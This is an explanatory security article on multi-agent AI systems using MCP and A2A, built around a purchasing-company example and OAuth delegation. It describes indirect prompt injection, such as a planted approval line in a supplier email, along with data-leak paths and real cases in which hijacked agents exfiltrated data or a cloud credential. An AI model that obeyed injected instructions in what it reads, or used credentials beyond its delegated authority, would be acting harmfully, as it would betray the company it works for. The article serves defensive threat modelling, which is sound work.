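# Securing AI agents that chain tools across systems and work with other agents

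## What agents and orchestrators are, and why connecting them creates risk

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing a tool call, reading the result and choosing the next call. The model only reads and writes text. An ordinary program carries out the actions the model writes down, such as searching an inbox or creating an order in an accounting system, and feeds back the results. Companies now connect agents to many services at once and let them hand work to other agents, some of which belong to other companies. The people who built those services mostly did not plan for them to trust one another, and much of the security problem comes from connecting them.

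### How an agent works

A model without tools can only produce instructions for a person to follow. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes a pattern in which the model produces a list of suggested steps, the user carries them out one at a time, and the model fills in anything missing from its input with guesses.

Tools close that gap. Before the model's first step, the surrounding program assembles a text called the context from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model reads the context and writes a tool call, a short structured passage that names one tool and the values to give it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the model writes an answer instead of another call. The model therefore never touches a service directly, and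 the program can in principle refuse any call before it runs. But the model relies almost entirely on the context, so anyone who can get text into it has some influence over the next call.

Suppose a company lets an agent do its purchasing. An employee asks for forty air filters for one of the plants, by Friday, at the best price. The agent looks up the part number in the stock system, searches suppliers' websites, reads the quotes in a shared inbox, checks the plant's budget and creates a purchase order. This is a tool chain, a sequence of tool calls in which later calls use earlier results. The chain is dynamic because the agent chooses the calls at run time. If a supplier replies that it no longer makes the filter, for example, the agent can add a search for a replacement.

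Long tasks fill up the context with web pages and half-useful results, so developers often split them. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, and a sub-agent is an agent that receives a part of it. In the purchasing company, the orchestrator assigns a research sub-agent, which has the web and inbox tools, to find suppliers who can deliver forty filters by Friday. Later it assigns a finance sub-agent, which has the accounting system, to raise the order. Each sub-agent runs its own loop on its own context. The orchestrator receives only the few lines the research sub-agent wrote at the end, not the pages it read, and those lines enter the orchestrator's context much as a tool result would. The company's system also keeps notes on suppliers and reads them in later sessions.

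### What MCP and A2A do

Two open standards, MCP and A2A, now carry much of this traffic. The A2A project compares them using the example of a car repair shop. A manager agent talks to a customer about a rattling noise and gives the job to a mechanic agent. The mechanic agent uses MCP to call its tools: a scanner that reads error codes, a database of repair procedures, and a lift. A2A carries the conversations, including the mechanic agent's question to an outside supplier's agent about whether a part is in stock. That question also crosses a trust boundary, a point where information or a request passes between parties with different authority or reliability.

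The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by programs called MCP servers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. Before then, a developer who wanted N applications to work with M services might have needed up to N × M separate connectors. With a common format, the developer needs only one client for each application and one server for each service, or N + M in total.

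Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) illustrates the exchange with a weather lookup. The client, a component of the agent's application, sends the server a request named tools/list. The server returns one entry, get_weather, with a one-line description and a schema (a formal statement of the inputs) that specifies a city name or zip code. The client passes this entry to the model. If the model picks the tool, the client sends a tools/call request with the location New York, and the server returns a line of text reporting that it is 72°F and partly cloudy. The client adds that line to the context, and the loop continues.

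The designers call such tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the situation. They add that a person should always be able to deny a call, but "should" in a standard marks a recommendation, so an application that never asks anyone can still conform. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview, each application decides how to use the model and manage its context, so MCP doesn't determine what happens to text once it arrives.

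In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers removed sessions from the standard, so each request now stands alone. A shopping server that has to remember a basket, for example, returns an identifier, which the model copies into its next call. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and carry it between tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also means that only the model's output links one call to the next. The maintainers report nearly half a billion downloads a month for the main MCP software libraries, though these counts include many automatic reinstalls.

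A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google launched in April 2025, is a standard for how agents find one another and exchange tasks. In one example from the specification, an agent sends another the message "What is the weather today?" The receiving agent opens a task, the standard's unit of work, and returns it with the status "completed" and an attached forecast of sun and a high of 75°F. In a second example, the request is to book a flight, and the receiving agent returns the task with the status "input required" and asks where the traveller wants to fly from.

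The MCP client filled in one field that the server had already declared, while the A2A client sent a sentence and left the other agent to work out what to do with it. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) stresses that the client receives only the other agent's card (a published description of its abilities, address and login requirements), a task number and the states the task passes through. The other agent's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden. In practice, systems use both standards, since an agent that receives a task over A2A will often call MCP servers to complete it.

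Neither Anthropic nor Google now controls its standard alone. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, and Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, five months after its first stable version, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) that the foundation had fewer than 40 members at its launch and now has more than 250. A Governing Board handles strategy, budget and membership policy, Techzine reported. A Technical Committee reviews proposals for new projects, and each of the foundation's eight "Platinum" members has one seat on it. These bodies oversee the standards, but whoever connects to a particular server or agent still has to decide whether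 to trust it.

### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Anyone can email a company's purchasing address. Suppose one of the quotes it receives includes, below the prices, a sentence telling AI systems that this supplier has already been approved and should get the order at once. A human buyer would find that odd, but the agent's program copies the email into the context alongside the company's own instructions, and the model may act on it. In an indirect prompt injection like this one, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. It is called indirect because the agent fetches the text itself, without the attacker typing anything into it. Current models resist many such attempts, but not all.

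How much harm the sentence can do depends on the agent's permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives a much older example, which Hardy calls a nearly true story, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The billing records were also in SYSX. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

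A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and had no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Banning all compiler output to SYSX would not work, because a user with proper access might want output there, and a list of forbidden names would need an update with every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. With capabilities, a customer could only give the compiler a file the customer had the right to write to.

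An agent that holds a company's credentials is a deputy of this kind, and probably an easier one to confuse. The Tymshare customer could change only a file name, whereas text in an agent's context can change the steps the agent takes. The customer also had an account and started the compiler himself, while the sender of a quote can influence the agent without any account or permissions in the purchasing company's system. Even the shopping basket in MCP has a mild form of Hardy's problem. The protocol's designers warn that the basket's identifier is "a name, not a capability", so a server with logins should check on every call whether the caller may use it.

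### Why connection adds risk

An agent with a single service can already fall for an injected instruction. More services and more agents make matters worse for three reasons.

Models read data and instructions as the same kind of text. A database can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so that a name which looks like a command does nothing, but a language model has only one channel. Developers can label the parts of the context and train the model to respect the labels, but the labels are also text, and nothing in the mechanism forces the model to obey them. Every new connection adds people who can write into the context. With MCP, these include whoever writes each tool description and whoever supplies each result. They also include whoever words the error messages, because the specification recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model so that it can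 correct itself. Sub-agents make the origin of a text harder to see. If the research sub-agent summarizes the doctored quote as "approved supplier, order at once", the orchestrator receives that line from inside the company's own system, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger.

A single agent also combines permissions from several services. The mail administrator lets the purchasing system read the shared inbox, and the finance department lets it create orders. Neither meant to let strangers place orders by email, but the two permissions together nearly allow it. Splitting the work among sub-agents does not by itself fix this, because the orchestrator can still pass what one sub-agent has read to another that can spend money. Hardy describes a similar problem at Tymshare, where the compiler's file-writing code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became wrong when the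 staff later added the permission for SYSX.

This pooling of authority gets worse quickly as a company connects an agent to more services. An agent with n services can carry information from any one of them to any other, so there are n(n − 1) possible routes, or 12 with four services and 90 with ten. A company that links ten systems by hand builds only the routes it wants. With MCP, the company doesn't have to build each route, so it loses an occasion to ask whether that route should exist.

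The third reason is that the agent chooses its path at run time, so nobody has reviewed it beforehand. In ordinary software integration, a programmer fixes the sequence of calls. When a manager approves a request, the program looks up the part, takes the price from the contract, creates the order and notifies the plant. A reviewer can read that code and check every call. An odd email from a supplier might stop the program or enter bad data in a field, but barring a bug it cannot add a step. An agent that has twelve tools and makes five calls can follow 12⁵ = 248,832 different sequences, even ignoring the values in each call. Most of those sequences are pointless, but the rest are still too many to review one by one. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, observe that most existing security frameworks assume deterministic control flow,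 in which a program follows known steps, and that multi-agent systems break this assumption. Companies accept this risk because they want a system that can adapt when, for example, a supplier stops making a part, which the fixed program cannot do.

Ordinary software can also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Hardy's compiler followed fixed steps and still destroyed the billing records. He wrote that finding the fault in advance would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and that even then the remedy would not have been clear. But a patient reader could have found those situations in the code, whereas no code sets out every situation in which an agent will act. And once the purchasing company hands part of a job to a supplier's agent over A2A, it cannot inspect that agent's calls even afterwards. It can see only the task's status and whatever the agent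 sent back.

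## Listing what the system can read, change and send

A company can list what an agent's calls can read, change or send, even though nobody can review in advance every sequence of calls the agent might make. Most later decisions depend on that list, because a company cannot limit or stop a connection it doesn't know about.

### The purchasing example

Suppose the purchasing company has reorganized its agents. An orchestrator takes requests from employees and directs three sub-agents. The mail agent can read the shared inbox and send email. The records agent can query and update the company's stock, price and supplier records. The payments agent can schedule or cancel a payment. When goods need collecting, the orchestrator finds a courier company's agent over A2A and asks it, for example, what a Friday delivery would cost. The purchasing company does not run the courier agent and may never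 have dealt with it before. If asking the courier agent counts as a tool, the system has seven. It still keeps notes on suppliers between sessions.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a tool call as Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′), where d is the tool, u the values the agent gives it, f the feedback, and s and s′ the state of the environment before and after the call. The formula suggests recording three things about each tool: the text it brings in (f), what it changes (the step from s to s′) and where the values go (u).

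| Tool | Brings in | Changes | Sends out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Text from anyone who knows the address | Nothing | Nothing |
| Send mail | A confirmation | Nothing inside the company | An email to any address |
| Query records | Prices, budgets, bank details | Nothing | Nothing |
| Update records | A confirmation | The company's records | Nothing |
| Schedule payment | A confirmation | Money the company will pay | An amount and a reference line, to the payee |
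| Cancel payment | A confirmation | Money the company will pay | Nothing |
| Ask courier | The courier agent's reply | Nothing inside the company | The question |

The last column is the easiest to get wrong, because actions that seem only to read or change data can also send it. Scheduling a payment, for example, sends the payee whatever is in the reference line. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects real cases of this mistake. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, and when the user opened an email, the request for the image could carry stolen data to an attacker. In the office software Notion, a researcher leaked a client list through the agent's web search tool, which sends search terms outside the company.

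### Making the inventory

The work starts with five lists: agents, tools, data stores, credentials and memories. The tool list should name the actual operations, since the labels on approval screens often hide them. Nguyen and colleagues describe a button marked "Schedule follow-up emails" that conceals five tools, one of which queries a customer database of 50,000 records. For each credential, the list should show which agents hold it and what it permits. Token scopes can narrow those permissions. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies often give all their agents the same database key because it is simpler, and the logs then cannot show which agent did what. For each memory, such as the supplier notes, the list should show which agents write to it and which read it.

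*Securing the Swarm* (Gentyala, 2026) advises companies to register every running agent in a central inventory. The company can do this for the three sub-agents, but it cannot register the courier agent by name before the orchestrator has found it. The inventory can instead hold an entry for "any courier agent" that lists everything the orchestrator may ever send it or accept from it.

The next step is to draw an arrow from each agent to every agent it can call. In the example, arrows run from the orchestrator to the three sub-agents and the courier agent, and each of them replies to the orchestrator. The sub-agents do not call one another, so anything that passes between them in a session goes through the orchestrator. The supplier notes also need arrows, because a note from Monday's email can reach the orchestrator on Thursday.

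Agents are hard to place on the drawing. The security firm Bishop Fox points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and that one process may trust it while another should treat it as a possible attacker. The mail agent, for example, is a trusted sender of the company's email, but its summaries of incoming email repeat what strangers wrote. The drawing should therefore show it as both an internal agent and a source of outside text.

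The next step is to mark untrusted inputs, private data and outward actions. An input is untrusted if someone outside the company can write it, which covers incoming mail and the courier agent's replies. The records are private data. Sending mail, scheduling a payment and asking the courier agent are outward actions. A single tool or MCP server can need several marks. For example, GitHub's MCP server let an agent read public issues that anyone could file, read private code and publish proposed changes.

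The last step is to trace every route from an untrusted input to private data, an outward action or a change, and to record which connections each route uses. The calls on a route may be far apart, since an email read in the first call stays in the context and can still influence the ninth. The list should include routes the agent would not normally take, because an attacker can prompt it to take them.

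The inventory goes out of date quickly. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (2026) found that initial assessments were often thorough but lost their value as developers added tools, edited the standing instructions or switched on a new memory. Leath and Huang recommend checking every proposed code change and showing the developer only the threats it adds.

### Chains, paths and the lethal trifecta

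With seven tools, the system can make 7³ = 343 ordered chains of three calls if it can repeat a tool. Adding three tools raises that to 10³ = 1,000, so about 43% more tools give almost three times as many chains. Far fewer chains connect a dangerous first call to a dangerous last call.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), describes three properties that together make a system vulnerable to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. In a system with all three, an injected instruction can lead the agent to fetch private data and send it out. Willison warned that MCP makes it easy to combine them by accident, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources.

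The purchasing system has two untrusted inputs, one private source and three outward actions, so it has 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 possible leak paths:

- incoming mail → records → outgoing mail
- incoming mail → records → payment
- incoming mail → records → courier agent
- courier agent → records → outgoing mail
- courier agent → records → payment
- courier agent → records → courier agent

Twelve of the 343 chains complete one of these paths, because the system can query the records before or after it reads the hostile text.

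None of the sub-agents has the whole trifecta. The mail agent reads untrusted text and can send messages, but it can't access the records. The records agent can read the private data but can't send it out. A company that checked each agent separately would find nothing wrong. But the orchestrator connects them, so the check has to cover the whole system.

The count is six if the records are the only private source. But the inbox also contains rival suppliers' quotes. A company that wants to keep those secret should mark the inbox as private as well as untrusted, which would double the count to twelve.

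A path on the map shows what an attacker could try, but many of those attempts fail against newer models. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 720 indirect prompt injections against three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. None succeeded. The models were running in "auto mode", which decides whether to allow an action without asking a person. Willison said he would like more independent confirmation, and he still preferred to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

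### What the trifecta leaves out

Suppose an email claims that a supplier has changed banks and asks the company to pay an overdue invoice into a new account. The email includes a name, an amount and an account number, which is all the payments agent needs. If the orchestrator treats the email as genuine, the company loses the money even though no agent has read private data.

Willison (2025) writes in *Prompt injection* that the one problem with the trifecta is that it covers only data theft, so paths to wrong changes need a separate count. In the example, either untrusted input could lead the system to update a record, schedule a payment or cancel a payment, which adds 2 × 3 = 6 paths. The table shows how both counts change when the company removes one connection.

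| Connection removed | Leak paths that vanish | Leak paths left | Wrong-change paths left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 | 6 |
| Read mail | The three that begin with incoming mail | 3 | 3 |
| Send mail | The two that end in outgoing mail | 4 | 6 |
| Schedule payment | The two that end in a payment | 4 | 4 |
| Courier agent | The four that begin or end with the courier agent | 2 | 3 |
| Query records | All six | 0 | 6 |

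Removing the records query ends every leak path but does not make the bank-details fraud any less possible. The courier link is probably the best candidate for removal. It is both an untrusted input and an outward action, so removing it eliminates seven of the twelve paths, and an employee could book deliveries by hand.

Willison argues that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove without making a system much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. OpenAI says the setting does not stop injected text from reaching the model or affecting its answers. A similar restriction in the purchasing system would leave most of the last column unchanged. A company can also restrict a connection without removing it, for example by letting the mail agent write only to known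 suppliers, though one of those suppliers may be the attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) aims to cover both kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do at most two of three things within a session: (A) process untrustworthy inputs, (B) have access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

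Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things can do harm even if it has no access to anything private or sensitive. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B was meant to include any system that matters, so an agent without B could change only things like a test environment. Meta then relabelled the overlaps "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the rule does cover the bank-details fraud, since a payment system is clearly sensitive. But whoever makes the inventory has to mark the payments agent as B even though it reveals no secrets, and someone thinking only about leaks would probably not do so.

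The rule also depends on what counts as a session. Meta treats a new session, with an empty context, as a fresh start. The purchasing system's supplier notes weaken that assumption, because they can carry a sentence from an old email into a session that reads no email.

### What the threat frameworks add

Path counting finds only what someone has already mapped. Published threat lists help identify what the map leaves out, but each has gaps when applied to a system of several agents.

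OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released a similar list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) covers ten risks: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Going through the list would remind the purchasing company that someone could forge a message from the courier agent, or that one false stock figure could set off a run of orders and payments.

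The list names kinds of attack but doesn't show how a company's own systems connect, so a company could consider all ten and still miss that its records can reach a courier. There is also less evidence for the risks that need several agents. In their announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a named incident for six of the ten risks, but none for insecure communication between agents or cascading failures.

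MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) published in February 2025, divides a system into seven layers (Huang, 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*). They are the models, the data, the software frameworks for building agents, the infrastructure they run on, the monitoring, the security controls, and the "agent ecosystem" in which agents interact with users and other agents. The user lists threats in each layer and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure, plants false data in the agent's store and so corrupts the next version of the model. This attack would not appear in an inventory of tool calls. The ecosystem layer fits the courier agent because its threats include tampered registries, impersonation and misleading descriptions of what an agent can do.

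MAESTRO is weaker at finding routes between agents in the same layers. Its first step includes the agents' interactions, but a search for attacks that cross layers may miss the route from an email to a payment, because the mail, records and payments agents all occupy the same layers.

Part of the work can be automated. Leath and Huang ran their own scanner, which uses MAESTRO's layers, on the code of an agent with five kinds of tool, including a command line and a database. In about three seconds it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Four of the threats were unchecked crossings of trust boundaries. Each looked minor alone, but together they showed that nothing checked the user's input between the model and the database. Reading code mainly covers the lowest three layers, however, and would not reveal a courier agent that the orchestrator finds at run time.

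Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure such gaps by scoring 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, in nine categories. OWASP's agentic security work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, and also scored highest for the design phase, when a company would first make its inventory. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office scored highest for development and operation.

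The 65.3% is less impressive than it sounds. It seems to be the average score divided by the maximum of 3. That would make the average about 1.96, just under the researchers' expected minimum of 2. If the lowest score is 1, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

A generative AI model produced about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of multi-agent systems. One certified professional did the initial review, and the literature search for each threat was unfinished at publication. The scores therefore measure how well each framework matches a largely machine-written list, which may differ from the attacks companies face.

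The comparison is more useful for showing weaknesses the frameworks share. Across all 16, the average scores were lowest for non-determinism (1.231), meaning that the same request can lead to different actions on different runs, and for data leakage (1.340). A framework alone is therefore likely to give a company little help with leaks, so the company will have to trace how data could leak through its own system.

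## Giving agents identities and limited authority across systems

Once a company has traced the routes an attacker could use, it can limit what each agent may do along them. Companies routinely limit employees' access by giving each person an account with set permissions. Limiting agents is harder because they act for somebody else. When the payments agent schedules a payment, the accounting system has to determine whose limits to apply: those of the employee who wanted the filters, the orchestrator or the payments agent.

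### How authority passes from a user to an outside service

Delegation means passing part of a user's or agent's authority to another agent for a task. Suppose Dana, a manager at the purchasing company, may pay suppliers up to $5,000. She asks the orchestrator to buy the filters, and the orchestrator assigns the payment to the payments agent. The payments agent calls an MCP server in front of the accounting system, and that server calls the bank. Dana's authority has gone through four handoffs. An access token usually carries this authority. It is a digital credential that lets its holder perform certain actions on a service for a limited time.

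The simplest arrangement is a service account that all the agents share. The accounting system receives the same account name for every request, so the account needs the highest limit of anyone who uses it. If one director may pay $50,000, an instruction injected into Dana's session can make the agent pay $50,000 too. Hardy's compiler had the same fault, because it used the staff's authority for every customer. The payment log records the shared account but not Dana or the agent.

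The orchestrator could instead pass along Dana's own token. Her $5,000 limit would then apply, and the log would show her name. But every agent in the chain could do whatever the token permits, which may include reading her mail or approving a colleague's order. The log would also look the same whether Dana made a payment herself or an agent made it on a stranger's advice.

Token exchange avoids both problems but takes more work to set up. The program that runs the orchestrator sends Dana's token and proof of the payments agent's identity to an authorization server, which issues a new token naming Dana as the user and the payments agent as the one acting for her. Under the internet standard for this, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (2020), the token can also list earlier agents in the chain, though services should base access decisions only on the user and the agent now acting. The new token can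 permit much less than Dana's, but the standard does not require this, so the company has to write the rule that limits it.

Token exchange is harder between companies. The courier agent belongs to another business, whose authorization server would not normally recognize Dana or the payments agent. The orchestrator can ask the courier agent about a Friday delivery without sending any of Dana's tokens. If the courier agent needs to do something in the company's systems, such as confirm a collection time, the company can issue it a separate token for that one action.

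### OAuth as MCP uses it

OAuth is a standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without knowing that person's password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies it to agents. Suppose the payments agent's client calls the accounting server without a token. The server rejects the call and returns an address where the client can find out which authorization server to use. The client opens the authorization server's login page in Dana's browser, and she approves the request. The authorization server sends back a one-time code, which the client exchanges for a token. In that exchange, the client must also present a secret it created at the start, so someone who steals only the code cannot use it.

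A token's audience is the service that should accept it. The client must name the intended MCP server when it asks for a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other service. A token stolen from the stock server then does not work at the accounting server. This protection depends on the authorization server, which may not support audiences even though the client must always name one.

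A token's scope is the list of actions it permits, such as reading files. If the client tries something outside the scope, the server should return an error that names the missing permission, and the client can ask for a new token. The client requests the old scopes along with the new ones to avoid losing permissions it already had, so its authority tends to grow during a long task. An agent that reads prices, then updates records, then schedules payments can end up with a token for all three. A company can prevent this by giving each sub-agent its own client and discarding tokens when a task ends.

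The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens because they limit how long a stolen token is useful. But long tasks often rely on a refresh token, which a client uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Someone who steals a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens after the old ones expire. For clients that cannot keep a secret, such as a program on a user's laptop, the authorization server must therefore replace the refresh token as the client uses it.

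The accounting server now has a token from the payments agent and needs to call the bank. It must get a separate token from the bank's authorization server rather than forward the one it has. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls forwarding "token passthrough" and gives several reasons against it. If the bank accepted tokens meant for the accounting server, anyone who obtained one could call the bank directly and skip the accounting server's checks. The bank's logs might also show the wrong party as the source of the request, which would make an investigation harder.

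Even with a separate token, the accounting server could become a confused deputy. Its bank token probably covers every payment the company makes, so the server has to check both Dana's limit and the agent's before using it.

An attacker can also exploit consent that a user gave earlier. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service but identify themselves to that service with one fixed ID. After a user approves the ID once, the service may store a cookie in the user's browser and stop asking. If an attacker registers a client with the MCP server and gets the user to follow a link, the service can treat the request as already approved and the attacker's client gets the user's access. The MCP server must ask the user to approve each new client before it contacts the outside service.

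### A $1,800 delegation

Suppose the forty filters cost $45 each, or $1,800 in total. The payments agent needs far less authority than Dana has.

| | Dana | Payments agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Any approved supplier | The filter supplier |
| Amount | Up to $5,000 | $1,800 in total |
| Duration | Until the company changes her role | Ten minutes |
| Actions | Everything her job requires | Schedule a payment |

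The authorization server should grant only permissions that Dana has, that the payments agent is ever allowed to have and that the task needs. If Dana can pay up to $5,000, the company caps this agent at $2,500 and the task needs $1,800, the server should authorize $1,800. The orchestrator can request less than these limits allow but never more.

If the payments agent follows an injected instruction to pay a different supplier, the accounting system rejects the payment. It also rejects a payment of $4,900 to the right supplier, or one of $1,800 made an hour later. These checks have to run in the accounting system or the server in front of it, because a limit of $1,800 in the agent's standing instructions would only be more text in the agent's context.

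The $1,800 limit must apply to the total the agent spends. If it applied to each payment, the agent could pay the supplier twice within ten minutes and spend $3,600, which is still under Dana's own limit. The accounting system therefore has to count what the agent has spent with the token. Agents can also overspend across tasks. If Dana's limit is $5,000 a month, three tokens of $1,800 would let her agents spend $5,400, so the authorization server must subtract what it has already granted from her limit.

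Narrow tokens also interrupt legitimate work. If the supplier raises the price to $60 a filter, the order costs $2,400 and the agent has to request a new token. The company could grant it automatically, since both Dana and the agent have high enough limits, or ask Dana to confirm the new price.

Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for this example because a scope such as "payments:write" permits payments without specifying a supplier or an amount. A later extension, OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests (2023), lets a client request a permission that includes those details. The standards that Model Context Protocol lists as the basis for its authorization rules include neither this extension nor token exchange, so the purchasing company would have to add them itself or keep the limits in its accounting server and look them up on each call.

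### How MCP's rules changed, and who has to follow them

MCP launched without a full authorization framework. Its first revision, in March 2025, added one based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In June 2025, the maintainers classified MCP servers as services that accept tokens and began requiring clients to name the server they wanted a token for. The stated purpose of this requirement was to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

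The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol let clients request permissions as they needed them. It also recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves. A client publishes a description of itself at a web address and uses that address as its ID, so it doesn't have to register with every authorization server it uses.

In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated the older automatic registration method, although it still works for now. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists new protections for clients that deal with several authorization servers. An attacker who controls one of those servers may trick the client into sending him a code that an honest server issued. The client must now record which server it chose and compare that with the issuer named in the response. It must also keep credentials from different authorization servers separate. When they announced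 the changes, the maintainers described this kind of mix-up as more common in MCP than elsewhere because one client often connects to many servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The issuer check still has a gap because authorization servers should include their names in the response but don't yet have to. If a server omits its name and never advertised that it would send one, the client proceeds without the check.

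Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these changes introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts and mostly clarify how to apply existing OAuth practice. A company that already runs OAuth well can therefore reuse much of what it has, but many of the duties still fall on whoever builds or configures each part.

| Duty | Who has it | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
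| Use authorization at all | Whoever builds the system | Optional |
| Name the intended server when requesting a token | Client | Required |
| Request only the scopes the task needs | Client | Recommended |
| Check the issuer if the response names one | Client | Required |
| Reject tokens meant for another service | MCP server | Required |
| Never forward a client's token | MCP server | Required |
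| Issue short-lived access tokens | Authorization server | Recommended |

The requirements apply only to systems that use MCP authorization. MCP servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the client should not follow the requirements. These servers instead take their credentials from their environment, where a developer may have left a key that never expires.

Developers do not always follow the rules, even where they apply. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says that developers still widely omit both the intended server's name and the audience check. Glama's design record *ADR-005* describes replacing two token checkers that broke the rules with one that checks the audience. A separate component exchanges the token when the server needs to call another service.

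In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) is more pessimistic about the July revision than Tabata is. Because the revision removes sessions, he argues, developers have to enforce security on every request. He warns that an identifier such as the shopping basket's becomes a valid credential for anyone who can read it in the conversation. This is true only if the server doesn't check who owns the basket. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends storing each basket under the logged-in user's ID, so that anyone else's request for it fails. But Kale is right that the protocol cannot do this for the developer.

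Companies can also manage access centrally. According to Descope, the July revision made Enterprise-Managed Authorization an official extension of MCP. With it, the purchasing company could control access through its own identity provider, the system that already logs employees in, instead of relying on each employee to approve the right connections.

### Stolen tokens and excessive permissions

In August 2025 attackers stole tokens associated with Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, and used them to enter customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and customer records. The Google Threat Intelligence Group dated the campaign from at least 8 to 18 August and found that the attackers systematically exported large volumes of data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

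The attackers didn't have to fool the chat agent. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that they also didn't need a password or have to defeat the second login step, because Salesforce trusted the tokens. An audience check would not have helped either, because the attackers used the tokens at the service meant to accept them. Expiry would have helped less than usual, since they had refresh tokens too.

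Narrower scopes would probably have reduced the damage. They might also have stopped it from spreading to other services, because the stolen data included passwords and keys for them. Some companies had connected Drift to their email, and the attackers entered a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft then revoked the affected tokens. OAuth's optional DPoP extension ties a token to a key only the client holds, but it would not stop a thief who can also use that key.

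A short-lived credential can still carry too much authority. Lisichkin (2026), in *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, describes how an attacker could take control of a Google Cloud project by posting a public GitHub issue, which anyone can do. Google used its programming agent, Gemini CLI, to sort incoming issues automatically. The workflow's settings listed the only two tools the agent should use, but under a name that the current version of Gemini CLI no longer read. Because the workflow also approved actions automatically, the agent could run any command. An attacker could therefore put an instruction in an issue to make the agent send out a cloud credential that the workflow had left in a file on the same machine.

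Google recommended this kind of login because it does not need a permanent key. The problem was a role that let the workflow's account impersonate any other service account in the project, including one with broad editing rights. In the purchasing example, this would be like giving the payments agent a token for $1,800 and also letting it issue itself Dana's token. An inventory should therefore count permission to impersonate an account as having all of that account's permissions.

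Lisichkin, who works for the security firm Pillar, demonstrated the whole attack path in his own copy of the workflow. Because he relaxed the agent's standing instructions to make it reliably attempt the command, the test does not measure how often Google's agent would have obeyed. When he had earlier tried to make a model copy out the credential, he recovered only about 900 of the token's more than 3,000 characters. Google said that the affected project was a sandbox it used only for sorting Gemini CLI issues. But Google had also published the setup script that created the role with excessive permissions, so other companies may have copied the problem. Within six days of Lisichkin's report in June 2026, Google had addressed the main issue. Its fixes tightened the tool limits, kept the agent from reading the credential file and restricted impersonation to a single account.

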